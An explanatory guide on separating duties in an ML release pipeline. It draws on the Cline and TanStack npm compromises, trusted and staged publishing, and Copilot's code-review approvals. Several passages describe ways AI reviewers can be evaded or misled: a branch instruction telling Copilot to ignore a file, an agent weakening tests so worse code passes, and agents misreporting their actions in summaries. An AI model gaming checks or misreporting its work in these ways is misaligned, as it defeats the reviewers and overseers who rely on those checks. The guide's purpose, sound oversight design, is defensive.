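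The replacement failed for npm because someone at Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked the npm page that lists an organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens but left out the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had npm and OpenVSX keys for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its old publishing keys.

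At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing the package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project that users hadn't asked for. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the correct token. It also told Khan that he had been right to doubt the replacement. The same token could have published malware, so the damage was small only because the intruder added harmless software.

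It is still unclear how the intruder got the token. Nobody had publicly confirmed the method when SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* appeared, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the intruder's identity and aims were also unknown. The shared cache is the most likely route. Khan found that nightly release jobs had failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way consistent with the use of a tool he had published to demonstrate cache tampering. But he couldn't tell whether the tampering had started with the sorting agent or whether another researcher was behind it. He only presumes that the person who published version 2.3.0 had exploited the same flaw. The anonymous email suggests that someone had the keys by February 10, but it doesn't show how they got them.

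### Checking storage, test keys and old keys

Whatever route the thief took, Cline's setup had three faults that an operator can look for in its own pipeline.

No role should be able to write to storage that a more powerful role reads. Cline has removed the cache from every job that handles publishing keys, and npm tells maintainers never to use caching in release builds. An earlier attack on the machine-learning project Ultralytics also used a tampered cache, which put a hidden cryptocurrency miner into two published versions, according to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (Nesbitt, 2026). Nesbitt adds that GitHub didn't show which cache entries came from jobs that handle strangers' input. Chen therefore has to list the shared caches, disks and temporary folders by hand, noting who can write to each one and which jobs read it.

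GitHub fixed part of this in June 2026. A job that outsiders can start may read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This change would apparently have applied to Cline's sorting job. Scheduled jobs can still write to the cache, though, and some of them handle strangers' text. The marketplace's data agent runs on a weekly schedule and reads delivery notes that any customer can write. If it ran on GitHub, the new rule wouldn't restrict it, so the release job should use no cache.

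Test and production releases need separate names and keys. Khan recommends publishing test versions as a different package, from an account that can't publish the real one. If the marketplace tries out candidates on a test site, that site should have its own model store and publishing identity. Chen can check the separation by trying to copy a dummy file to the live store with the test identity. The copy should fail.

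An operator also needs to confirm that an old key no longer works. Cline now tests the revoked key itself and compares key fingerprints, instead of relying on a management page. After canceling retrain-bot's key, Chen should keep one copy, try to log in with it, and delete it once the cloud provider has refused it. The test takes about a minute, and it would have revealed Cline's mistake eight days before anyone used the token.

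### Trusted publishing

After the incident, Cline switched all its npm releases to trusted publishing, which removes the need for a stored key. A maintainer tells the registry in advance which repository and job may publish a package. The job then gets a short-lived token through OpenID Connect, much as the marketplace's agents do. GitHub made trusted publishing generally available on npm in July 2025, and Python's registry, PyPI, also offers it. For public projects on GitHub or GitLab, npm also attaches a signed provenance statement that links each package to its source code and the job that built it.

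Turning on trusted publishing doesn't disable a package's ordinary tokens. GitHub said in its announcement that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized", but npm says in its documentation that it still accepts tokens as well. This may have mattered at Cline. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* infers from the package's metadata that Cline already had trusted publishing and that the intruder bypassed it with a long-lived token. To prevent this, a maintainer has to choose a separate setting that disallows tokens for the package.

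Trusted publishing also relies on everything that runs inside the authorised job. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, in about six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker had tampered with a shared cache by submitting a code change from outside the project, and that TanStack's release job later loaded the altered files. The attacker never stole an npm token. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attacker took the job's identity token from the memory of the machine running it, and npm accepted the releases through TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing link. npm's documentation is therefore too reassuring when it still describes the tokens used in trusted publishing as ones that "cannot be extracted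 or reused".

TanStack's release job both ran tests and published packages, and the malicious code ran during the tests. The example job in npm's documentation has the same weakness, because it installs packages, builds, tests and publishes under one identity. A job that only published a finished file would not have needed to load the cache. The attacker might still have corrupted the build, but would then have needed someone to approve the result.

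### Staged publishing on npm

Later that month, GitHub introduced such an approval step, which it describes in *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*. An automated job submits a finished package to a queue, where the public can't install it. A maintainer can then download the exact file, compare its hash with the expected one, and approve or reject it. Approval requires a second factor, such as a code from the maintainer's phone, so a job can't use its trusted-publishing token to approve a package.

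A maintainer can also bar the job from publishing directly. This has been the default for new trusted-publishing settings since September, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Maintainers can't approve a package until npm has scanned it for malware. The table shows what each kind of credential allows.

| Credential | Submit to the queue | Publish directly | Approve |
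|---|---|---|---|
| Job's token, limited to staging | Yes | No | No |
| Job's token, with direct publishing allowed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-lived token that skips the second factor | Yes | Yes, unless the package disallows tokens | No |
| Maintainer's own login | Yes | Yes, with the second factor | Yes, with the second factor |

Staging alone wouldn't have stopped the intruder at Cline, who could have published directly with the old token. GitHub plans to stop long-lived tokens from publishing directly in January 2027, as it announced in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). An old trusted-publishing setting can also allow direct publishing. A package can have up to ten of these settings, and a job needs to match only one, so a job that matches a forgotten setting can still publish directly even if a newer setting doesn't allow it.

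If TanStack's job had been limited to staging, the 84 malicious versions would have waited in the queue. Whether that would have stopped their release depends on how carefully the maintainers looked. npm is introducing batches of up to 100 packages that a maintainer can approve with a single second-factor check. One batch could have held all 42 TanStack packages, but only one version of each. Batches are reasonable for large projects, which would otherwise need dozens of separate approvals for every release, but they also make it easier to approve packages without reading them.

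The second factor proves only that a person was present. Any maintainer with publishing rights can approve a package, including the one who wrote the code and submitted it. That maintainer can also skip the queue and publish from a laptop with the same second factor, so by the marketplace's count, publishing on npm still takes only one person.

An operator can narrow this gap by giving publishing rights only to people who don't write the code and leaving all submissions to the automated job. The programmers then can't release anything alone, but the approvers still can. Outsiders may notice if an approver does, because a release from someone's laptop would normally lack the package's usual signed statements. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, advised package users to watch for the sudden absence of these statements.

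### Signed model files

A model usually has several files, including its weights and settings, and swapping one of them can change how it behaves. The Open Source Security Foundation published a signing format for this problem (OpenSSF, 2025). The signer lists every file with its hash, then signs the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. IBM signs some of its Granite models, though it still calls the feature experimental. It tells users to check both that the signature is valid and that it came from a particular IBM email identity. The second check matters because a valid signature from the wrong signer proves very little, as with the release gate's evidence records.

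A company also has to protect its signing key, including from its own staff. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes replacing the permanent key with a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Each signature goes into a log, so an employee can't secretly release a model in the company's name, provided somebody reads the log. OpenSSF has also proposed that sites hosting models sign each one with the uploader's identity, which would show who uploaded a model but not who approved it.

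At the marketplace, Ben's approval identity should sign the list of files, and the publishing identity shouldn't have a signing key. The live servers can then check Ben's signature before loading a model. The list should include the file with the blocking threshold, because a threshold that suits one model may block far too many orders with another.

### Publishing models on Hugging Face and AWS

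Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing for models on June 8, 2026, in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*. A job receives a token that lasts an hour and can write to only one repository. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* recommends restricting access to a particular branch and job file, not just to a GitHub repository. The site attributes each of these uploads to a system user rather than a person and records which job it came from.

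The guide doesn't describe an equivalent of npm's queue, where a person approves an upload before it becomes public. Anyone with the "write" role on a repository can publish to it and also choose which jobs may publish to it. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four organisation-wide roles (read, contributor, write and admin), and none is for approval alone.

An operator can still separate building from publishing by using two repositories. The training job writes to a private one, and only the release job can write to the public one. Companies on the Enterprise plan can put the repositories in different resource groups to give Ana write access to the first and only read access to the second. Approval then has to happen in the operator's own release gate, before the release job requests a token from Hugging Face.

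Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a closer match for a separate approver. Its SageMaker Model Registry keeps track of a company's models, and since November 2024 it has let customers define stages such as development and production, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages* (2024). At each stage, a model can be pending approval, approved or rejected. Administrators can control who may set each combination of stage and status. AWS gives the example of preventing a data scientist from moving a model into production.

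In AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples*, a data scientist can approve a model for development but can only request its move to staging. A quality specialist can approve or reject it at the testing stage, then request its move to production. Approving it for production takes a third role. This arrangement is much closer to the marketplace's rules than anything npm or Hugging Face offers, but customers have to set it up themselves. The example permissions also apply to every model in the account, so a company that copied them unchanged would let the fraud team's data scientist update other teams' models.

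Chen should also check that the release job can't deploy a model unless it is labeled "approved" in the registry. A simple test is to submit a rejected dummy model to the release job in a test environment and confirm that the job refuses it.

### Who may switch back

When a new model starts blocking honest customers, the marketplace needs to restore the previous one quickly, without giving more people the power to publish. npm's permissions show one way to do this. People who install a package without choosing a version get the one tagged "latest". A maintainer can let a job move such tags without letting it publish directly. The job can then switch users back to an earlier version, but it can also point the tag at any other published version, including one with a known security hole.

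The marketplace can set tighter limits by having Chen create a rollback identity that can change the current-model setting but can't add files to the live store. The setting would accept only the last four models that were live, excluding any that Ben has withdrawn. A rollback should restore the model and threshold that Ben approved together.

Both the on-call engineer and an agent that watches for errors could use this identity, and Ben would get an alert each time. Someone who hijacked the agent could at worst bring back a model up to about a month old. That could let some newer kinds of fraud through until Ben saw the alert, but they couldn't put an unapproved model live.

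## Choosing reviewers who are independent of the work

No new model goes live at the marketplace without Ben's approval, but his approval protects customers only if he is independent of the work. An independent reviewer meets four conditions:

1. They neither requested the change nor made any part of it.
2. They don't answer to whoever did, whether for pay, promotion or their next assignment.
3. They see the evidence themselves, instead of relying on the maker's summary.
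4. They can refuse, and the change then doesn't go ahead.

Ben meets all four conditions for the weekly candidate, because his own evaluation job produces the results he reads. If he read only Ana's release note, he would fail the third condition, even if she was honest. He would fail the first condition for a policy change he proposed himself, so the finance director decides those.

An AI reviewer can also meet the conditions, unless whoever made the change controls the reviewer. If Ana can edit the prompt of the agent that reviews her work, the agent isn't independent of her.

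### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub is a good test case because it offers both an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it. Copilot cloud agent takes a task, writes the code on a separate branch (a working copy) and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main code. GitHub reports in its advice to large customers that agents are already among the top contributors in many organisations by number of pull requests.

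The cloud agent can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. According to GitHub, a human has to review and merge the agent's work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that an approval from the person who requested the work "won't count toward the required number". Without this rule, a developer could ask the agent for a bad change and then approve it as if a colleague had written it. Each of the agent's commits also lists the requester as co-author, so the log connects the change to a person.

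If a repository requires one approval, these rules mean two people have to cooperate to merge an agent's change. GitHub also holds automated jobs on the agent's changes until someone with write access allows them to run, since those jobs may have access to secrets. Administrators can skip this step to get test results faster, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. Skipping approval is reasonable for jobs that only run tests, but not for jobs with publishing keys.

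### When Copilot's approval counts

Copilot code review originally only commented on pull requests. Since September 1, 2026, it has been able to approve them, and its approval can count towards the number a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the limits. The feature is off by default, administrators can block it for a whole company, and a repository's administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve. GitHub cancels the approval if someone adds a commit after it.

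Copilot is probably allowed to approve changes that its own cloud agent wrote, though GitHub doesn't state whether it is. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended full reviews to the agent's pull requests. Where administrators have enabled approvals, Copilot can satisfy the approval requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", and GitHub lists no exception for the agent's work. The rule that a human must review that work suggests otherwise, but GitHub had published it by April, months before Copilot could approve anything. The newer wording in *Review output from Copilot* requires only "another reviewer".

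An operator can settle the question in a few minutes by asking the agent for a small change in a test repository that requires one approval, requesting a review from Copilot, and checking whether they can then merge the change.

If Copilot's approval counts as the required review, the separation is much weaker. Suppose Ana asks the agent to change the training code. Previously, Dalia or another colleague had to approve the change. Now Copilot can approve it and Ana, who asked for it, can merge it. Three identities still appear in the log, but the change needs only one person instead of two.

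Ana may also be able to influence the reviewer. Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. Ana could therefore add a line telling Copilot to ignore a certain file, and Copilot would read it while reviewing her change. GitHub advises customers to require human review of any edit to these instruction files. An operator that lets Copilot approve changes should also prevent it from approving edits to those files.

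By default, one file configures the working environments of both the agent and the reviewer, so a bad edit can affect both, though GitHub lets customers create a separate file for the reviewer. When Copilot raises an objection, a developer can click a button to have the cloud agent fix it, and Copilot then decides whether the fix is good enough. Copilot has closed its own comments this way since September, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026).

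Copilot also skips some files, including those that list the outside packages a program installs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, notes that attackers use these files to slip in malicious packages, and that an attentive person might notice an odd name. GitHub does check packages that its agent adds against a database of reported malware, but a new malicious package won't be in it. It is unclear whether Copilot would approve a change that touched only skipped files, and Cornelißen suggests testing this as well. Copilot's reviews now list the skipped files in one place (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026).

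A similar gap existed before AI reviewers. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop people from using an automated job to approve a change that no other user had reviewed. It still allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing jobs. In both cases, the repository requires a number of approvals but doesn't require that they come from people. Cornelißen adds that many companies have promised a customer or auditor that a second person reviews every change, so developers should check what their company promised before turning on Copilot's approvals.

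For someone who works alone, Copilot's approval is better than no review at all. GitHub itself recommends supplementing Copilot's reviews with human ones.

### Different models, same mistakes

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Studies using exam questions suggest that language models, even those built by different companies, often make the same mistakes.

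*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of tests. When two models from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing independently and at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Pairs from the same company matched about two percentage points more often than other pairs, so using different companies made little difference. More accurate models also matched more often, which is a reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem.

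*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer.

Confidence doesn't reliably identify mistakes that models share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four GPT and Claude models tested gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is too small to establish how often this happens.

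An operator with several AI reviewers should let any one of them hold a change, even though this causes more false alarms. Copilot's more thorough reviews now use three models, and another model combines their findings. That last model could dismiss a correct objection raised by one of the three.

There is also evidence that several agents can do better than one. GitHub reports that when it replaced the single agent in Copilot's cheaper reviews with a group, developers acted on 47% more of the serious findings per review, and reviews cost about 8% less. The 47% figure counts only faults that Copilot found and developers fixed, so it doesn't show how many the group missed.

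### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of faults, and c is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they miss exactly the same faults). The share that both miss is

p² + c·p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty changes and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1², or 1%, of those changes. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 faulty changes, of which the first reviewer lets 100 through.

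| Correlation | Caught by the second reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 82 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer catches only 36 of the 100 faults that the first one missed. An independent reviewer who misses half of all faults would catch 50 of those 100. A mediocre check of a different kind may therefore add more than a second excellent model.

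The 60% from HELM measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so it isn't comparable to the 0.6 in this example. But the HELM results allow a rough estimate of the correlation. Pairs from different companies agreed on about 69% of all questions. Where at least one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. Combined with the 60%, these figures imply that an average model got about 29% of questions wrong, and that both models in a pair got about 16% wrong. Independent models with the same error rate would both have been wrong on about 8%, so the correlation is about 0.4.

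*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. If the two effective votes come from the usual formula for effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)c), the correlation c is about 0.44, close to the HELM estimate.

Reviewing a fraud model is different from taking an exam, so the marketplace shouldn't assume the 0.4 figure applies to its own reviews. Part of the correlation also comes from some questions being hard for everyone, and a human reviewer would find some faults hard for the same reasons. The marketplace could measure the correlation in its own reviews by giving both reviewers the same set of changes with known faults and counting how many both miss.

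### When a model reviews its own work

Models also tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias and notes that researchers have paid little attention to reducing it. The bias may extend to answers that merely resemble the judge's own, a risk that *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) raises for code review.

A model's bias toward its own code is hard to measure because the model may rate that code highly for a good reason, such as the code being better. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) deals with this by comparing each judgement with test results. Each piece of code gets a judge's score of 1 if the judge rates it correct and 0 if not, and a test score of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The bias coefficient is the average of the judge's score minus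 the test score. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the judge is too generous on average.

Suppose a model judges ten pieces of its own code, five of which pass the tests. It accepts those five and three of the five faulty ones, so its coefficient is 3/10, or 0.3. For ten similar pieces by another model, it accepts the five good ones and only one faulty one, which gives 0.1. The difference of 0.2 suggests that the first model favours its own code, though a real comparison needs far more than ten examples. In the coefficient, wrongly rejecting a good change cancels out wrongly accepting a bad one, so a release reviewer should count accepted faults separately.

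Removing the author's name may reduce bias, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels identifying who wrote a text can bias a model's judgement in either direction. Even without the name, a model may favour a familiar style, so it is safer not to have the same model write and review.

### Experiments with a second person

Many companies require two people to make sensitive decisions, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Laboratory evidence that it reduces corruption is weak. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) had people play a standard corruption game and found that adding a second decision-maker increased corrupt behaviour. The partners' messages suggest that this happened because arguments about their own profit dominated the discussion and crowded out concern for others.

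Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, tested a bribery game in which two people decided whether to offer a bribe. Adding the second person made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This is mildly encouraging for a pipeline that releases a model every week. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, a critical review of anti-corruption methods, uses the four-eyes principle as one of its six examples.

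These games are a poor match for Ben's job, because the players decided together and could profit from corruption. Ben doesn't gain from a bad release, and that shouldn't change. If the marketplace paid both him and Ana a bonus for releasing on time, he would be much more like the players in Schickora's game.

Friendly colleagues may also find it awkward to check each other. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to cheat for money and assigned each of them a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy. In a second study, leaders gained this benefit when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at their own expense. Ben could examine the data behind every fourth candidate as a fixed rule, so that Ana doesn't take a check as an accusation.

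The reviewer should also come from a different team where possible. *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues, 2020) found that people who resemble each other are more likely to cheat together.

### Approval by habit

An honest reviewer may still approve changes without reading them. Cornelißen describes a bot that opens so many pull requests to update packages, 30 a week, that the person responsible just clicks through them. In that case, Cornelißen argues, a machine that reads the change is a better reviewer than a person who doesn't.

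The example comes without data. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of requests, but that doesn't prove carelessness either, since most requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is stronger evidence of carelessness.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults, and an inattentive person who checks its work catches 13.6% of those it missed. Together they miss 8.6% of all faults. Replacing the person with a second AI reviewer whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's would reduce that to 6.4%, even though the second AI would also miss most of the faults the first one missed. To do better than the second AI, the person would have to catch more than 36% of the faults the first one missed.

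Ben has a good chance of doing so because he judges only one candidate a week, while Anthropic's testers judged dozens of requests in one sitting. The marketplace should protect this advantage by not asking him to approve trivial requests.

### Matching the reviewer to the stakes

| Change | Reviewer |
|---|---|
| Spelling or layout in internal documents | Fixed rules, such as a script that checks links and formatting |
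| Code for internal charts and reports | Fixed rules, then a model from another developer |
| A new candidate, a labelling rule or an agent's prompt | A person who neither requested nor made it |
| Permanent deletion of old models or logs, or a replacement for the release gate | Two people who neither requested nor made it |

Fixed rules suit changes where a program can recognise every mistake that matters. Fatigue and stylistic preferences don't affect their results, but they catch only the mistakes someone thought to write down. The release gate already applies such rules to candidates, so Ben can concentrate on what they can't check, such as whether a sudden improvement is too good to be true.

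A model from another developer is useful for reviewing changes that are easy to reverse. The HELM results suggest that it will make many of the same mistakes as the first model, so the main benefits are that it isn't judging its own work and that the operator can give it separate instructions and settings. Copilot's customers can't choose which models review changes, and GitHub didn't name the three it now uses, so an operator that wants to be sure the reviewing model differs from the one that wrote the change needs a separate reviewing service.

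A person should review anything that could harm customers before anyone noticed, or that changes how the marketplace measures harm. Cornelißen suggests letting Copilot approve documentation, translations and tests, but keeping it away from login and payment code. Tests need more caution, because an agent that gets a weaker test approved can then submit worse code that passes it.

Two reviewers are worth the delay when a mistake would be permanent or would disable other checks. They should write down their decisions before discussing them, since otherwise the second may follow the first. They can also check different things. Before the marketplace deletes old models, for example, Ben could check whether any fraud dispute still depends on them, while Dalia checks whether the rollback list includes them.

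### Signs of an empty review

The most obvious sign that a reviewer is approving work without checking it is speed. If Ben approves a candidate eight seconds after the request, he hasn't read the results. Speed is little help in judging an AI reviewer, since Copilot usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds. Other signs are approvals from someone who never opened the evidence, a burst of approvals just before a deadline, and comments that never lead to a change. An operator can also look for changes on GitHub that only Copilot approved, because GitHub now labels Copilot's reviews in the data that other programs can read.

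A long period without refusals is also suspicious, but the degree depends on how many candidates deserve refusal. Suppose one candidate in ten has a fault that the gate can't detect, and Ben catches 90% of these faults. He would refuse 9% of candidates, and the chance of no refusals in 13 weeks would be 0.91¹³, or about 29%. Over a year it would be less than 1%. But if only one candidate in 50 had such a fault, Ben would have about a 39% chance of going a year without refusing any.

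The marketplace can get a clearer answer by testing Ben. Once a quarter, the finance director could have Dalia prepare a candidate with a fault that the gate won't detect, such as training data that leaves out a country, and set the release job to reject that candidate whatever Ben decides. If Ben approves it, the marketplace should find out whether he had the time and information to notice the fault before blaming him for missing it.

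## Auditing whether the separation holds

The finance director can plant a faulty candidate each quarter to test whether Ben reads what he approves. That test won't reveal a role that someone gave Ana in July and revoked the same week, or a shared folder that lets the training agent reach the live servers. To find problems like these, the marketplace has to audit the whole arrangement.

An audit of design tests whether the current roles would prevent the harm, and an audit of operation tests whether they did prevent it throughout the year. A pipeline can pass one and fail the other. Suppose that on December 1 Ana can only train models. The design is sound, but in July, while Ben was on holiday, Chen and a colleague moved Ana from the trainer role to the approver role for three days, and she approved a candidate she had trained. Or suppose a badly written role let Ana approve candidates all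 year, but she never did. Every release would look correct, even though the role would not have stopped her from approving a candidate she had trained.

Many companies that sell online services show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses their security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year, so a customer who wants to know whether separation held needs a Type 2 report.

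Ana, Ben, Chen and Dalia all hold or grant powers in the pipeline, so none of them should run the audit. Someone from another department or an outside firm could do it. The auditor needs to read every role, setting and log, but shouldn't be able to change any of them.

### Effective access, traced to people

The auditor starts with a list of every identity, role and storage rule, exported directly from the cloud provider because a list Chen prepares could leave out an account, by mistake or on purpose. A script then works out each identity's effective access.

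1. List the permissions in the roles the identity has.
2. Add the permissions of every role it can take on or grant.
3. Add the permissions of every job whose code, settings or definition file it can edit.
4. Add the permissions of every job that runs files from storage the identity can write to, which is probably how Cline's publishing keys leaked.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list stops growing.

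Suppose the release job loads a script from a shared tools folder that the training identity can edit. The training identity has only been assigned permission to train, but it can also publish by changing the script.

The auditor then traces each identity to whoever can rewrite the agent's instructions, replace its model or copy its credential. The register of agents is a useful start, but it may name someone who has since left. The auditor combines the powers of all the identities each person controls, checks the result against the conflict table, and recalculates how many people it would take to use all six powers.

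In the example, Ana controls the training identity, so she can both train and publish, which the table forbids. The live servers would still refuse a model that Ben hadn't signed, so she couldn't release one alone. The auditor should report the conflict anyway, because the servers' check is now the only control that prevents her from doing so, and nobody at the marketplace knows that.

### Trying what the rules forbid

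The script can miss a route, and a cloud provider's settings don't always do what an administrator expects. The auditor should therefore log in as each agent in a test environment and attempt the actions that agent shouldn't be able to take. Five agents and six powers make 30 combinations. Six are legitimate, since the policy and approval agent has two powers and the others have one each. The system should block the other 24. It should also block each agent from giving itself a new role, which adds five attempts. The rollback identity and the emergency role need their own short lists of attempts.

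The auditor should also try the six legitimate actions. If they fail too, the refusals may be due only to an expired token or a mistyped path. Jing ran into this problem in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, which tested an agent with a separate gate, executor and auditor. Some test commands never reached the agent, and a missing setting caused "path not found" errors in others, so the initial results looked plausible but were wrong. The auditor should record the reason for each refusal and count only the refusals that come from the access controls.

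The test environment also needs to be isolated from the live system. When Jing first tried to run attacks with the sandbox switched off, two commands reached the live installation through a network path and deleted a protected file. A check that ran after every case detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file. The test environment's permissions also have to match the live ones exactly, or the auditor will be testing a copy that behaves better than the live system. Comparing fingerprints of the two sets of role definitions takes seconds and shows whether they match.

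### Reconstructing all 52 releases

For the audit of operation, the auditor can check every release of the year and should start from the live servers' own record of which model they loaded and when. Starting from Ben's 52 approvals, the auditor would find a release for each one but could miss a 53rd model that went live without approval.

From each model on the servers, the auditor works backwards through the hashes and confirms that:

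- Ben's approval names this exact model and came before the release;
- the gate had valid evidence for every check in the policy that applied that day;
- the training record names approved code and a dataset that the data agent had finished;
- wherever the conflict table requires different people, different people controlled the agents on those dates.

The last check requires a history of who controlled what, because a list of current owners would not show that Ana was an approver for three days. A script can do nearly all of this in minutes, and the auditor can then investigate the releases that fail.

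Checking only a sample of releases would save little effort and would often miss violations. If one of the 52 releases broke the rules and the auditor picked ten at random, the chance of missing it would be 42/52, or 81%.

### What 59 clean samples prove

Agents take many more actions than there are releases. Suppose the marketplace's agents take 400 actions a week, or 20,800 a year. A script can check every action against the permission list, but some questions need a person's judgement, such as whether the data agent had a good reason to read one customer's entire order history. For those questions, the auditor can examine a random sample of actions.

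If a share p of all actions break a rule, the chance that n randomly chosen actions include no violation is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of actions violated the separation, the chance of finding no violations in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. An auditor who examines 59 random actions and finds no violations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 5%. With 58 actions the chance is 5.1%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

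This is a weaker result than it sounds, because 5% of 20,800 is 1,040 violations. Stronger claims need larger samples:

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean random samples needed | Violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,040 |
| 1% | 299 | 208 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 21 |

Sampling is very unlikely to find a single serious act. If one action in the year was disastrous, a sample of 59 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every approval, policy change, role grant and permanent deletion, and sample the routine work.

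If one of the 59 samples shows a violation, the result supports only a rate below about 8%. An auditor who wants to tolerate one violation and still claim a rate below 5% needs 93 samples, and has to choose that number beforehand. Otherwise it is tempting to keep adding samples until the result looks acceptable. The team under audit shouldn't pick the sample, and the auditor should draw it from the whole year, including rushed periods such as the week before the holidays.

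### Role grants and emergency access

Finally, the auditor reviews every change to who can do what. To find unrecorded changes, the auditor takes the roles from January 1, applies every grant and removal in the log, and compares the result with the roles on December 31. If Ana gained the "on-call" role during the year and no log entry explains it, someone changed her access without recording it.

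This comparison won't show a grant that Chen made and reversed within the year, as happened in July, so the auditor also has to read the individual entries. Each should list the person who asked for the role, the person who granted it, a different person who confirmed it, and an end date. The auditor then checks who really controls the confirming account and whether the access ended.

The emergency role is used a handful of times a year, so the auditor checks every use instead of a sample. For each one, the auditor confirms that someone other than the engineer reviewed it on the next working day, and that the old blocking threshold was restored on the Monday unless Ben approved the new one. A missing review should be recorded as a finding even if the engineer acted sensibly.

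### What a log entry must hold

All of these steps depend on the logs. NIST's control on the content of log records, AU-3, requires an entry to establish what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it turned out, and who or what was involved. Compliance guidance that Jing summarises adds the person who authorised the action and the result of any policy check. For a release at the marketplace, a good entry would look like this:

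| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 10:15:02 on March 3, live model store |
| Identity | Publishing agent, for which Dalia is responsible |
| Software | Version of the release job's code |
| Action | Add a model file |
| Object | The candidate's hash |
| Authority | The number of Ben's approval |
| Result | Succeeded, or refused with the reason |

For a step that uses an AI model, the entry should also record the model and the fingerprint of its instructions. The log should include refused access attempts, so that Ben knows if the training agent tried 40 times to open the test orders, even if it never succeeded. It should omit credentials and customers' full details, since many people may need to read it.

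The system should log each action when it happens. If the log relies on a summary the agent writes at the end of the job, a crash can erase the evidence, and the agent can omit actions or report them incorrectly. It is better for the training store to record who wrote to it than for the data agent to report what it wrote.

An agent that can overwrite the log can destroy the evidence of what it did. A hijacked agent might delete the relevant lines, and a well-behaved one might clear an old log because the disk was full. Like Jing, the marketplace should keep its log where the agents can't change it, such as in a separate cloud account that neither the agents nor Chen control. The pipeline's systems could add entries, but nobody could edit existing ones.

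A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry's hash, hᵢ, covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Editing an entry from April changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But someone who controls the whole file could recalculate every later hash. To make this detectable, the log service can send its latest hash to the outside auditor each evening. The recalculated hashes would then fail to match a hash the auditor received in April.

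### Entries that never reach the log

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that a log can lose a large share of its entries without an attacker, because several programs write to it at the same time.

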